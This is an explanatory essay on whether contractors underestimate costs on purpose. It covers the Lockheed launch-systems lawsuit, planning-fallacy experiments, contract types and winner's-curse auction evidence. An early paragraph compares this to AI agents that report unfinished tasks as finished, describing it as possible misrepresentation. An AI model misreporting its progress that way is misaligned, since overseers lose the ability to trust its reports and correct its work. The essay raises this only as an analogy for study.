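# Do contractors underestimate on purpose? Strategic misrepresentation and honest optimism in estimates and claims

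## What is in dispute when a contractor's estimate proves too low?

Governments and companies that hire contractors to build railways, aircraft or computer systems have to base their decisions on estimates of how much the work will cost and how long it will take. Those estimates usually prove too low. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a study of major projects in 20 countries in which nine out of ten overran their budgets. The dispute is about whether the people who produced the low estimates believed them or knew they were too low.

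One contract shows how hard it can be to tell a deliberate underbid from a bad guess. In 1995 the US Air Force hired a predecessor of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin to modernise the software and hardware behind space launches at Vandenberg and Cape Kennedy. The final offer was $432.7 million, but the Air Force went on to pay more than $900 million. This account comes from *Hooper v. Lockheed Martin Corp* (2012), a federal appeals court opinion from the Ninth Circuit in a suit by Nyle Hooper, a former Lockheed engineer who alleged that the company had underbid on purpose. Mike Allen, one of the cost estimators, testified that staff were told to lower their estimates without regard to actual costs. However, he also thought the bid's inputs were "bad, bad guesses" rather than false, though he had seen workings for the bid and not the final version. The Air Force had noticed before the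 award that Lockheed understated the risks, and it still rated the offer "realistic".

People who oversee AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks and report the result) face the same question. When an agent reports an unfinished job as finished, the overseer has to work out whether the agent misrepresented what it had found or made a mistake.

### Three explanations and a mixed case

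*Strategic misrepresentation* means giving an estimate or progress figure one does not believe, to win approval, a contract or payment. *Optimism bias* is a sincere tendency to expect lower costs, shorter schedules and better results than actually occur. Its best-known form is the planning fallacy, in which people are optimistic about their own task even though they know that similar tasks overran.

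*Selection of the lowest bid* can make the winning estimate too low even if no bidder lies or is biased. When several firms estimate the same job honestly, some too high and some too low, a buyer who takes the lowest bid will tend to choose the firm that most underestimated the cost. Economists call this the winner's curse. It probably explains less of the Lockheed case than of most, since Lockheed's offer was not the lowest and the Air Force ranked cost below four other factors.

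Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the blunter terms "deception" and "delusion" for strategic misrepresentation and honest optimism. They also consider a third explanation, bad luck, which is the one managers usually give. Bad luck may well explain a single overrun, but it does much less to explain why forecasts err in the same direction on project after project, because an estimator who knew how much usually goes wrong could have allowed for it.

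An estimate can fall between a lie and an honest mistake. An estimator whose job depends on a low number may talk herself into it, discounting each warning until the figure looks reasonable. In this kind of motivated self-deception, she believes the number when she states it, but only because it suits her or her employer. Allen's testimony would fit this, with pressure from above and bad guesses below. McKinsey's *Better forecasting for large capital projects* describes experience in corporate investment that would also fit. It reports "little, if any, truly malicious manipulation", but describes people who become more loyal to their own division or boss than to the company, and whose projects still go to the board with costs too low.

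Flyvbjerg and colleagues regard delusion and deception as complementary explanations and concede that the two are often hard to separate in practice. They offer a rough guide to where each should dominate, based on whether the forecaster's interests match those of the people relying on the forecast and whether the forecaster gets frequent, clear feedback. Meteorologists have no reason to lie and learn quickly from their errors, so their forecasts are close to unbiased. Founders who own most of their start-ups gain nothing from fooling themselves but have little experience to learn from, so their errors are mostly honest. Computer-game companies release titles often enough to know how long the work takes, yet they keep announcing dates they miss, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute to deception meant to hurt rivals' sales. One-off concert halls and stadiums combine poor feedback with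 bad incentives. The guide can suggest which explanation is more likely for a type of project, but it can't establish what happened in a particular bid.

### The figures one project produces

"The estimate" is a series of figures prepared by different people. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give the example of a local government that wants to build a tunnel across a large city and needs state money to do it.

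Before any builder is involved, the local government's planners and consultants draw up a budget estimate. A low figure helps the tunnel beat other projects competing for the same funds, and the next election usually comes before the bills are due. A higher figure would leave more room for problems, but the tunnel might then never be built. The consultants also want the client to hire them again. One planner, interviewed for earlier research on British transport projects, said that "you will often as a planner know the real costs" but that it is difficult to pass them on, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. The state treasury would prefer a balanced figure but knows less about the project than its promoters do.

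The Sydney Opera House is the famous case of a budget made to win approval. The government of New South Wales published a figure of 7 million Australian dollars before an election, and the building cost 102 million. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, told Flyvbjerg that the published budget was an eighth of the real one, so the true overrun was only about 100 percent and "the rest was politics". He was defending a father who had taken the blame, and his figures are rough, since a real budget of 56 million would make the overrun about 82 percent. Still, his account illustrates how a single overrun can be largely deliberate but also include a substantial honest error, and how the builder may be responsible for neither.

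Next, the local government invites bids. Outsiders easily confuse the cost a contractor expects with the price it offers. A higher price earns the contractor more if it wins the job but makes winning less likely. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that builders offer the lowest price they can because they know they can often renegotiate later. A buyer can commission an independent estimate to compare with the offers, as the Air Force did before it chose Lockheed.

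Once work begins, the contractor reports progress and an *estimate at completion*, the current forecast of the contract's total cost. *Cost growth* is the amount by which actual or forecast cost exceeds a stated earlier estimate, the baseline. A low forecast keeps the buyer from cancelling and postpones an unpleasant conversation. The buyer's project office may also welcome it, having promised the original budget to its superiors. A high forecast can help a contractor that wants more money early, or wants to look good by finishing below the forecast. These reports also lag behind events for an innocent reason. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that people anchor on the first estimate and revise it too little.

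The contractor then asks for more money. A *change order* amends the contract, altering the work and usually the price. A *claim* is the contractor's formal demand for more money or time under the existing contract. A low number helped the contractor when it bid, but a high one helps it now, provided it can trace the extra cost to something the buyer did. The claim also helps the contractor defend its bid, since the original estimate may have been sound if late designs and altered requirements caused the overrun. The buyer will want to blame the estimate. The gap between $432.7 million and $900 million alone cannot show how badly Lockheed estimated, because work added after the award would also widen it.

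### Who pays when the cost runs over

How much a contractor gains or loses from a low estimate depends on the type of contract. Under a *cost-reimbursement contract*, the buyer pays the contractor's allowable costs plus a fee. The Air Force chose this type for the launch systems because it thought the requirements were too uncertain for a realistic fixed price. Lockheed's bid was therefore a forecast of what the Air Force would pay, and the Air Force bore most of the risk that the forecast was wrong. Lockheed bore some of the risk too, because its fee depended partly on spending less than the estimate. The low estimate helped Lockheed win the work but made the fee harder to earn.

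Under a *firm fixed-price contract*, the contractor bears the risk instead. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs US federal purchasing, defines it as a contract whose price is not adjusted for what the work costs the contractor. If the job costs more than the price, the contractor pays the difference.

Between these lies the *fixed-price incentive contract*, in which buyer and contractor share overruns up to a ceiling price, above which the contractor pays everything. The FAR's *16.403-1 Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts* (2026) has the parties negotiate four things at the outset: a target cost, a target profit, a ceiling and a formula for adjusting the profit. Take a target cost of 100, a target profit of 10 and a ceiling of 120, in millions of dollars, with the buyer paying 60 percent of any overrun. The price is then

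price = 100 + 10 + 0.6 × (actual cost − 100), but never more than 120.

Suppose the work costs 130. The overrun is 30, the buyer's share of it is 18, and the formula price is 128. The ceiling limits the price to 120, so the contractor loses 10. The formula price reaches the ceiling at a cost of about 116.7, and the contractor bears every dollar of cost above that.

The table compares this contract with a cost-reimbursement contract with a fixed fee of 10, and with a firm-fixed-price contract at 110. The 60/40 split is assumed to apply to savings as well. Each cell shows what the buyer pays, then the contractor's profit or loss.

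| Actual cost | Cost-reimbursement, fixed fee | Fixed-price incentive | Firm fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100; +10 | 104; +14 | 110; +20 |
| 100 | 110; +10 | 110; +10 | 110; +10 |
| 115 | 125; +10 | 119; +4 | 110; −5 |
| 130 | 140; +10 | 120; −10 | 110; −20 |

A contractor with the fixed fee earns 10 whatever happens, so a knowingly low estimate does it little harm beyond damage to its reputation. Under a firm fixed price, the same estimate leads to a loss unless the contractor can reopen the price. It can sometimes do so through change orders and claims, which rely on clauses that allow even the ceiling in an incentive contract to be adjusted.

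The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order of 30 April, made fixed-price contracts the default for US agencies on the grounds that cost reimbursement gives contractors little reason to control costs. Large contracts of other types now need written approval from the head of the agency. The order exempts research and the pre-production development of major systems from that approval. This exception is substantial because a firm price is hardest to set for such uncertain work.

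### A low price and a false statement

Underbidding can mean two different things. A contractor may offer to do a job for less than it expects the job to cost. Under a fixed-price contract, that offer is a promise the contractor can keep by absorbing the loss. Or a contractor may tell the buyer that it expects a cost of 100 when it expects 150, or that the work is 80 percent complete when it is half done. Those statements of fact are false when made, whoever ends up paying.

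US federal procurement rules do not bar an offer merely because it is below cost. *Quadrant Training Solutions, JV* (2024) is a decision of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contract awards. The losing bidder for an Air Force training order had offered $280 million and the winner $159 million. The loser argued that nobody could staff the work properly at the winner's price. GAO replied that below-cost prices are "not inherently improper" and treated a low offer as a business decision, though it did not find that the winner's price was below cost. Agencies ordinarily judge whether a price is "reasonable" by checking whether it is too high. For a fixed-price award, they may check whether a price is too low to be realistic only if they have told bidders in advance, and the Air Force had said it would not check. GAO applied the same rule in *Mustang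 Survival Manufacturing, Inc* (2026), a dispute over submarine escape suits.

A contractor that bids low may plan to recover the money later. The FAR's *3.501-1 Definition* (2026) calls it "buying-in" when a contractor makes an offer below anticipated cost and expects to raise the contract amount after award or overcharge on follow-on work.

When a buyer agrees to reimburse costs, the proposed cost does little to bind the contractor, so the buyer has good reason to test it. Ward & Berry's *GAO Sustains Protest Over CIA’s Faulty Cost Realism Evaluation* (2026) describes a competition in which the CIA raised a bidder's proposed costs because it thought the promised efficiencies were unrealistic. GAO upheld the bidder's protest, so a buyer's power to correct an estimate has limits.

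A central issue in Hooper's suit was whether a cost estimate can be false. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims for public money. Lockheed argued that an estimate is a judgment about the future and so cannot be a false statement. The trial court agreed, but the appeals court did not. Judge Harry Pregerson's opinion for the panel, quoted by Courthouse News, treats a bid as fraudulent if it "is not what the defendant actually intends to charge". A contractor who gives an estimate also tells the buyer what it expects to charge, and it can be lying about that when it makes the estimate.

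Courts sometimes say that a contractor manipulated its cost estimates. Circuit Judge Sutton wrote that United Technologies had done this while trying to win as many contracts as possible in an Air Force competition for fighter engines in the early 1980s. Hooper's case against Lockheed reached a jury in March 2014. Lockheed argued, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Jury Reaches Verdict* (2014), that there was no evidence it had kept back a "true estimate" while giving the government a "false estimate". The jury found for Lockheed. The Air Force had by then paid more than twice the bid, but Hooper had not proved that anyone at the company expected it to.

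## Why do honest estimators err in the same direction?

Even if everyone at Lockheed believed the bid, that would not explain why contractors' estimates are mostly too low. Honest mistakes ought to be too high about as often as too low. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) traced this kind of error to the way people put a forecast together.

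### Adding up the plan

An estimator can forecast a job by going through the plan, putting a cost or duration on each step, and adding them up. Kahneman and Tversky called this the internal approach, and most later writers call it the inside view. She can also set the plan aside and look at how similar jobs turned out, which is the outside view. People tend to take the inside view even when they have the records for the outside one. Kahneman and Tversky thought that detailed knowledge of a project strengthens this tendency, because the more someone knows about a job, the less it seems to resemble any other. A team that has spent months on a single bid must be very prone to this.

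The inside view errs low because a plan describes the job going well. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather behaves. Each of these problems is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be large. Take a plan of 20 steps, each with a 95 percent chance of going as planned. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them do is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

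If the chance for each step is 90 percent, the result falls to 12 percent.

The same thing happens to costs. Suppose each of the 20 steps costs $5,000 when it goes well and $15,000 when it doesn't. The plan adds up to $100,000. If each step has a 95 percent chance of going well, one of the 20 goes wrong on average and adds $10,000, so the expected cost is $110,000. The estimator's total is too low even though she gave the most likely cost of every step. Real steps sometimes come in under budget too, but a $5,000 step can't save more than $5,000, and it can overrun by $50,000. Real steps also go wrong together, as when one strike stops several trades. That makes a project with no overruns more likely and the bad overruns worse, but the average stays at $110,000.

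Estimators know that things go wrong, so they add an allowance. Kahneman and Tversky expected such allowances to be too small, because people anchor on the plan's total. When Eurotunnel, the Channel Tunnel company, sold shares to the public in 1987, it told investors that a 10 percent allowance for unforeseen construction costs would be reasonable. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the tunnel cost twice the forecast. But Eurotunnel had shares to sell, so its 10 percent may not have been an honest mistake.

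### Forecasts by students

Kahneman and Tversky argued mostly from examples. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five studies of psychology students. In the first, the researchers telephoned 37 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished before the researchers stopped keeping records had predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they had predicted.

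The second study, with 104 students, tested whether students believed their predictions or made them to look diligent. Each student named a piece of schoolwork and another task that they meant to finish within a week. The researchers told some of them that the purpose was to check how accurate their predictions were. Students who only wanted to make a good impression should then have become more careful, but this group was as optimistic as the rest. On average, the students were 74 percent sure of finishing their schoolwork by the date they gave, but only 37 percent of them did.

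In a third study, 78 students were asked to think aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3 percent were about what might get in the way, and 1 percent were about past problems. This largely fits the inside view, although people can't always report what drives their judgments. The students seldom mentioned their deadlines, for instance, even though their predictions tracked those deadlines closely.

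#### Asking for the worst case

Asking people to imagine things going wrong may not be enough to correct their optimism. Buehler and colleagues also asked the thesis students when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it could. Their answers averaged 49 days, while they actually took an average of 55, though with so few students the difference could be due to chance. About half finished by their worst-case date.

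In the first experiment in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000), 78 students wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario of how they would complete an assignment. The realistic scenarios were much like the best-case ones. Writing a worst-case scenario made no significant difference to when students then said they would really finish. None of the students expected to miss the deadline, but a fifth of those the researchers could follow up did.

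The students might have ignored the worst cases because those cases were far-fetched. So in a later experiment the researchers asked 98 students to write either a plausible or an implausible story about filing their tax returns. Plausibility mattered when the story was optimistic, but pessimistic stories had no effect whether they were plausible or not.

#### Reminders, and forecasts for someone else

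Reminding people of their record does little to reduce their optimism either, unless they have to apply it. In their fourth study, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks. One group predicted when they would finish without any prompt. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished. A third group recalled this too, then worked out what date it implied for the tutorial and described how they might come to finish then. In the fifth study, 123 other students predicted when members of the unprompted group would finish.

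| Who made the forecast | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted date | Average error, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Student, after recalling past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Student, after applying past work to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |
| Another student | 8.5 | 6.8 | 68% | 2.7 days |

Applying past experience to the present task removed the optimism on average, but the typical forecast was as far off as before (last column). Some students had become too pessimistic, offsetting those who were still too optimistic. This would help a buyer with a hundred contracts much more than a buyer with one, because the errors would cancel across the budget.

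The outside forecasters erred on the late side. Nearly half of them mentioned the other student's history, compared with 2 percent of the students forecasting for themselves. Newby-Clark and colleagues found a similar contrast when they showed the tax stories to 98 outsiders. Those who read an optimistic story expected the return 22 days before the deadline, and those who read a pessimistic one expected it 6 days before. The outsiders took the pessimistic stories seriously, but the writers did not. The researchers concluded that people disregard pessimistic scenarios for their own tasks because they don't want them to be true. The outsiders also knew less about the writers' plans, which may account for some of the difference.

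#### How far the result holds

Later researchers have found the same bias many times. *Backward planning*, a paper on whether planning from the end of a task helps, cites studies of personal, academic and work-related tasks. But *Self-regulation of time* (2022) reports disagreement over whether people underestimate or overestimate how long they spend on a task, and distinguishes this from predicting the date they will finish. A thesis can be three weeks late because its author was busy with other things, even if it took no more hours of work than predicted. The experiments above are all about finishing dates, so they bear more directly on contractors' schedules than on their costs, which depend largely on the hours worked.

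### From students to firms

Most of these students also had little to lose, whereas a contractor on a fixed-price contract can lose millions. Buehler and colleagues point out that finishing a tutorial a day later than predicted has almost no consequences if the student still meets the deadline.

There is some evidence that professionals underestimate. Kahneman and Tversky, as well as Buehler and colleagues, cite a 1970 study by Kidd in which engineers consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take. Kahneman and Tversky add that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it, but give no figures. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen found that 60 to 80 percent of software projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, with average overruns of 30 to 40 percent. The RAND Corporation, a research institute,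 examined 44 chemical plants that used new processes and belonged to firms such as 3M, DuPont and Texaco. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the plants cost more than twice the first estimates, and a year after start-up about half were producing less than 75 percent of their intended output.

We can't tell from overruns like these whether the estimators were sincere. The chemical companies were building for themselves and had no outside customer to mislead, but a manager who wanted a plant still had to persuade the board. An experiment with estate agents, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues also describe, is better evidence of sincere error. Researchers gave experienced agents a booklet about a house and varied the listing price in it by up to 11 percent either way. The agents visited the house and valued it. Their valuations followed the listing price, and they insisted that it had no influence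 even after they heard the results. This is good evidence that experience doesn't protect people from anchoring. It isn't evidence of optimism, since the agents erred upward or downward depending on the listing price. But in a construction project the anchor is the plan, which is usually too low.

So the mechanism probably does carry over from students to professionals. How much of a particular overrun it explains is much harder to say.

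### Shouldn't professionals have learned by now?

There are psychological reasons why experience might teach estimators less than it should. Unlike a student writing a single honours thesis, a large contractor may have bid for hundreds of jobs and seen most of them overrun, so one would expect its estimators to have started adding the usual overrun to their estimates. Some researchers go further and treat the persistence of overruns as statistical evidence of lying.

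One reason is that feedback is slow and noisy. Years can pass between an estimate for a railway and the final bill, and by then the client has changed the route and prices have risen, so the estimator can't easily tell how much of the overrun was her own error. She can also blame each overrun on a specific event, such as a late drawing or a bankrupt supplier, and she may well be right. Buehler and colleagues found that students gave more temporary and more specific causes for their own late work than they gave for a friend's. An estimator who explains past overruns this way may not expect the next one.

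Faster feedback might help, and programming is a good place to test this because tasks can be short. Gruschke and Jørgensen had five student developers and ten professionals repeatedly judge how uncertain their estimates were, do the programming task, and then see how far off they had been. Most were over-confident at first. Attempts to train software developers with this kind of feedback have generally had disappointing results.

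Staff turnover makes learning harder still. McKinsey notes that other companies often recruit executives after a landmark project is approved but before it is finished. Estimators change jobs too, and some probably never find out how accurate their estimates were. Promotion may also favour optimists, even when nobody lies. An estimator with low numbers gets more projects approved than a realistic colleague does. If managers promote people on that record, optimists will end up reviewing everyone else's estimates.

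These replies are more convincing about individuals than about companies. A contractor's accounts department knows what past jobs cost, and comparing those costs with the original bids isn't difficult. Slow feedback and turnover don't explain why a firm with fifty years of accounts would fail to make the comparison, or would make it and leave its estimating unchanged. A firm that corrected its estimates would have to bid higher and would win less work, so it has a reason not to examine its past errors too closely.

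### Believing the number that suits the employer

Kahneman and Tversky allowed that wishful thinking sometimes plays a part in the planning fallacy, but they treated it mainly as a failure to use the available information. Newby-Clark and colleagues' experiments suggest that what people want matters more than Kahneman and Tversky allowed. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier et al., 2008) summarizes earlier experiments that also suggest this. The error grows when people have an incentive to finish quickly, and shrinks when they have an incentive to predict accurately. Since the incentive to finish quickly did not reward people for predicting that they would, those who gave lower forecasts had no obvious reason to lie and probably believed them.

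Ordinary review can apply this pressure within a firm. Suppose an estimator arrives at 150 for a job her manager hopes to win at 110. The manager asks her to justify every line, and she finds defensible savings. The manager would not have questioned an estimate of 110. After a few bids, she learns to look for savings first, and 110 begins to seem like the natural answer. McKinsey describes analysts in a similar position, who have an incentive to please the executives who hired them and get no reward for telling the boss that an idea won't work. No experiment described here followed estimators through such a process, so applying the findings on student forecasts to firms is an inference.

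If the inference is right, an estimator's sincerity doesn't rule out the influence of incentives. The pressure and the bad guesses that Mike Allen described at Lockheed could both have been real. If a court finds that estimators believed their figures, it has settled that they didn't lie. But their employer may still have given them incentives to believe those figures, and the same incentives will apply to the next bid.

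## Can the lowest bid be too low without bias or deceit?

The winner's curse can make a winning bid too low even when the estimator isn't optimistic and has no manager to please. The size of this effect depends on how many firms bid and how widely their estimates vary.

### The lowest of several honest estimates

Suppose several firms estimate the cost of a job that would cost any of them the same amount, C. Their estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The standard deviation σ measures how large the errors typically are: about two thirds of the estimates fall within σ of the true cost. Then

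average lowest estimate = C − k × σ,

where k depends only on the number of bidders.

For two bidders, k is about 0.56. Their estimates differ by 1.13σ on average, and the midpoint between them is right on average, so the lower estimate falls short by an average of half the gap. Each extra bidder adds another chance of a large underestimate, so k keeps growing, but more and more slowly. The table uses a true cost of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

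| Bidders | k | Average lowest estimate | Chance that the lowest estimate is below the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 94.4 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 91.5 | 88% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 88.4 | 97% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 84.6 | 99.9% |

With five bidders, the winner's estimate averages 88.4, so the actual cost of 100 is about 13 percent more than the winner expected. If every firm adds 10 percent to its estimate for profit, the winning bid averages about 97 and the winner loses about 3 on average. Someone who saw only the winning estimates would find nearly all of them too low and might well suspect the whole industry of optimism or lying, even though all five bidders' estimates average 100.

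Selection is unlikely to be the main reason why a job costs twice the winning bid. For the lowest of five estimates to average half the true cost, σ would have to be 43% of that cost, which would mean the firms were hardly estimating at all. Selection also works only on errors that differ between firms. If every bidder relies on the same misleading soil survey, they will all share its error, and choosing a different bidder wouldn't help.

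### What a careful bidder adds

A firm that understands this will bid based on what the job will probably cost *if its own estimate turns out to be the lowest*. In the five-bidder example, that is 11.6 more than the estimate. If all five firms add 11.6 to their estimates, the lowest bid averages 100 and the winner breaks even, so any profit has to be added on top. The allowance grows with the number of rivals and is 15.4 with ten bidders.

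Economists use "winner's curse" for two different things, as Kagel and Levin (2001) point out in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*. Theorists usually mean the gap between a bidder's estimate and what it should expect the job to cost if it wins, which exists even when every bidder allows for it. Experimenters usually mean the losses of bidders who fail to allow for that gap. Those bidders misjudge what winning implies, but they may have been realistic about the job itself.

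If even one firm is careless, the buyer will often end up with a contractor that has underestimated the job. Suppose four of the five firms protect themselves by adding 11.6 and the fifth adds nothing. The fifth will win about half the time, instead of a fifth of the time, and lose about 6 on average when it wins.

### When costs really differ between firms

The effect weakens when the job would cost some firms less than others, because a low estimate may then reflect a real advantage as well as an error. One contractor may have idle crews, for instance, or a depot near the site. In the Michigan highway auctions that Somaini studied, the median bidder was 26 miles from the project and the median winner was 17 miles away.

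If firms' true costs have a standard deviation of τ, again with a normal distribution, the winner underestimates its own cost by an average of

k × σ² / √(σ² + τ²).

With five bidders and σ = 10, this is 11.6 when all firms have the same costs. It falls to 8.2 when τ is 10 and to 5.2 when τ is 20. The buyer also gains from the differences in cost, because the lowest bidder is more likely to be a firm with low costs.

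### Oil leases and jars of coins

The idea became known through the oil industry, where companies bid for drilling rights and the highest bidder tends to be the one that most overestimated the oil. *A Model of Rational Competitive Bidding* (1969) had already shown how bidders should behave when they are unsure what they are bidding on, in both lowest-bid and highest-bid auctions. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, who worked for the oil company Arco, named the idea in "Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations" (1971). According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had won everything it bid for in one sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and it wanted the three to keep that from happening again. They thought the whole industry had the same problem. They wrote that, leaving aside the cheap leases from before 1950, oil companies had earned less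 in the Gulf of Mexico than they would have from a credit union.

Many economists didn't believe that oil companies were falling for the winner's curse. Kagel and Levin describe the objection that companies losing money year after year ought to notice and bid less. Oil companies might also have had a strategic reason to complain publicly of overbidding, in the hope that their rivals would bid less next time. Later lease data did not settle the matter. Companies lost money on average on tracts with seven or more bidders, which is consistent with ignoring the curse. But most tracts attracted fewer than six, so the companies may have allowed sensibly for the number of rivals they expected and then met more.

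Kagel and Levin describe a 1983 experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson had MBA students bid for the value of jars of coins and paper clips. Each jar was worth $8. The students' guesses were too low on average, at $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. A few extreme bids strongly affected that average, and the students had no practice and no feedback between auctions. Still, the experiment illustrates how the winner can be far too optimistic even when the typical bidder is too pessimistic.

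### Construction executives in the laboratory

*A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (Dyer, Kagel and Levin, 1989) compared how economics students and five executives from construction companies around Houston bid in auctions won by the lowest bid. The executives averaged more than 20 years in the industry, and all but one had spent many of those years preparing bids.

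In each auction the researchers drew a true cost at random between $50 and $250, the same for every bidder. Each bidder received a private estimate that was equally likely to fall anywhere within a maximum error of the true cost. The maximum error was $6, $12 or $24, and the bidders knew which. The lowest bidder won and received its bid minus the true cost, with losses taken from a starting balance. Because the errors were spread evenly instead of following a bell curve, the break-even allowance with n bidders is (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the maximum error. When the maximum error is $12, a bidder should add $7.20 to its estimate with four bidders and $9 with seven, before any profit.

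In 24 auctions with four bidders, the executives lost an average of $1.01 per auction. Bidders who allowed correctly for the winner's curse would have made an average of $5.42. The executives' loss is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between their result and $5.42 is too large for that. Two thirds of the winning bids were below the break-even level, almost exactly the same share as among the students.

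The researchers then added two experienced students to make seven bidders. The executives raised their bids slightly, when they should have raised them more. At a distance of $12, average losses rose from $0.57 to $1.98. In some of these auctions, the researchers also announced the highest estimate that any bidder had received. This should have lowered the winning bid by about $1.60 if everyone had been allowing for the curse, but the winning bid rose by $2.91, presumably because the announcement made the most optimistic bidders realise how low their estimates were. That result rests on only 11 auctions.

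The experiment gives unusually good evidence that a low bid can be an honest mistake, because the executives had almost nothing to gain by underbidding on purpose. They could not ask for change orders or hope for follow-on work. The one remaining possible motive was that a bidder who can lose no more than a starting balance may do well to gamble, an objection Hansen and Lott raised to similar experiments in 1991. Kagel and Levin reply that almost all the bidders in their experiments had balances large enough to make gambling unprofitable. They also cite experiments by Lind and Plott, who got much the same results even though their subjects had agreed to work off any debts by photocopying and running errands.

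### Why these executives were still in business

If the executives had bid like this at work, their companies would have gone bankrupt. Dyer and colleagues concluded that the executives had learned rules of thumb for the kind of job they knew, and that these rules were no use in an unfamiliar auction. Similarly, students who had already taken part in at least one such experiment made an average of $4.32 per auction against two or three rivals in Kagel and Levin's drilling-rights version. Against five or six, the same students lost an average of $0.54, because they bid more aggressively when they should have become more cautious.

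This suggests that the winner's curse does the most harm where experience helps least. Dyer and colleagues expected it to be strongest in new markets and in markets that firms often enter and leave. A contractor that has priced many ordinary jobs may still be in much the same position as an executive in the laboratory when it bids for the first computer system of its kind.

Dyer and Kagel (1996), in *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, give three reasons why the construction industry copes with the risk of bidding too low. First, experienced contractors learn ways of evaluating jobs that keep them from doing so. Second, differences in cost between firms matter a great deal, and the laboratory had removed them. One executive had asked the experimenters, "What is my overhead at this time?" Third, the industry has ways of letting a contractor escape after bidding too low.

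A contractor that has bid too low can sometimes withdraw its bid. *Bidding Blunder*, in Roads & Bridges, traces state laws on withdrawal to a 1900 US Supreme Court case about an engineer who had copied his figures wrongly in the rush to bid. *Mistakes in Bids* explains that the usual rule covers clerical errors but not errors of judgment. A contractor in Iowa got out of its bid because someone had written down a subcontractor's price wrongly at the last minute, but a contractor that had merely expected too much of its pile-driving crew would have been held to its price. This rule gives a winner whose bid is far below the rest good reason to search its paperwork for a clerical error once the buyer publishes all the bids.

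Change orders can also recover part of a loss. But everyone Dyer and colleagues interviewed had stories of projects that lost a lot of money, so these ways of escaping a loss are far from complete. They still make honest and deliberate underbidding harder to tell apart, because a firm that expects to escape a loss has less reason to add the full allowance, even if it sincerely believes its estimate.

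A firm's own staff can also cancel out its allowance for the winner's curse. Kagel and Levin report a story from a geologist at a major oil company, where the bidding department had started to bid well below the geologists' valuations and was winning very few leases. The geologists wanted to drill, so they raised their valuations. The equivalent in construction would be an estimator who lowers her figures because she knows that management will add an allowance for the curse. The firm would then be deceiving itself without intending to deceive the buyer.

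### Evidence from road and bridge contracts

In real auctions, a contractor facing an additional rival has to accept less profit to have a chance of winning, but it also needs a larger allowance for the winner's curse. If the increase in the allowance outweighs the cut in profit, more competition will raise the price.

Hong and Shum (2002), in *Increasing Competition and the Winner's Curse*, estimated that this happened in a large share of the New Jersey construction auctions they studied. The size of the effect is uncertain. Hong's 2000 draft, which used bids from 1989 to 1997, estimated that the median cost to the state rose by about 30 percent as the number of bidders went from three to six. In a later draft by Hong and Shum, the rise was about 15 percent. The 2000 draft also found that highway work came close to the case in which the job costs every firm the same, while in bridge repair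 the differences between firms also mattered.

If Hong and Shum are right, contractors knew about the winner's curse and raised their bids to allow for it. That supports the claim that honest estimates differ enough to matter. But it makes selection a weaker explanation for contractors' losses, since bidders who fully allow for the curse don't lose money on average.

De Silva and Rosa (2025), in *Winner's Curse and Entry in Highway Procurement*, studied 448 bridge contracts that Oklahoma put out to bid between 1997 and 1999. Bridge work is suited to studying the curse because contractors may not know the state of the soil until they dig. The number of bidders made almost no difference to the bids. This might also happen if contractors' costs were related but known to them in advance, so De Silva and Rosa fitted a model without any uncertainty about costs. It predicted that bids would fall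 more with added competition than they did. In their preferred model, uncertainty about a firm's own costs accounts for about a fifth of the variation in estimates. With their figures, the formula above implies that if four bidders took their own estimates at face value, the winner would underestimate its cost by about 9 percent. De Silva and Rosa assume instead that contractors make the full allowance for the curse, and calculate that winning bids on a typical bridge would be 4.4 percent lower if no allowance were needed.

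This raises the question of whether a buyer should limit the number of bidders. De Silva and Rosa simulated a scheme in which contractors first compete for the right to bid. The state's net cost on a typical bridge fell by 3.8 percent with two bidders and by 3.4 percent with three, but the winning bid rose by 10 percent with two and by 3 percent with three. The state saved money only because contractors paid for the right to bid, so limiting the number of bidders without charging them would have raised its costs. De Silva and Rosa report that Somaini reached a similar conclusion in Michigan, where fewer bidders made the winner's curse less severe but did not lower the state's costs.

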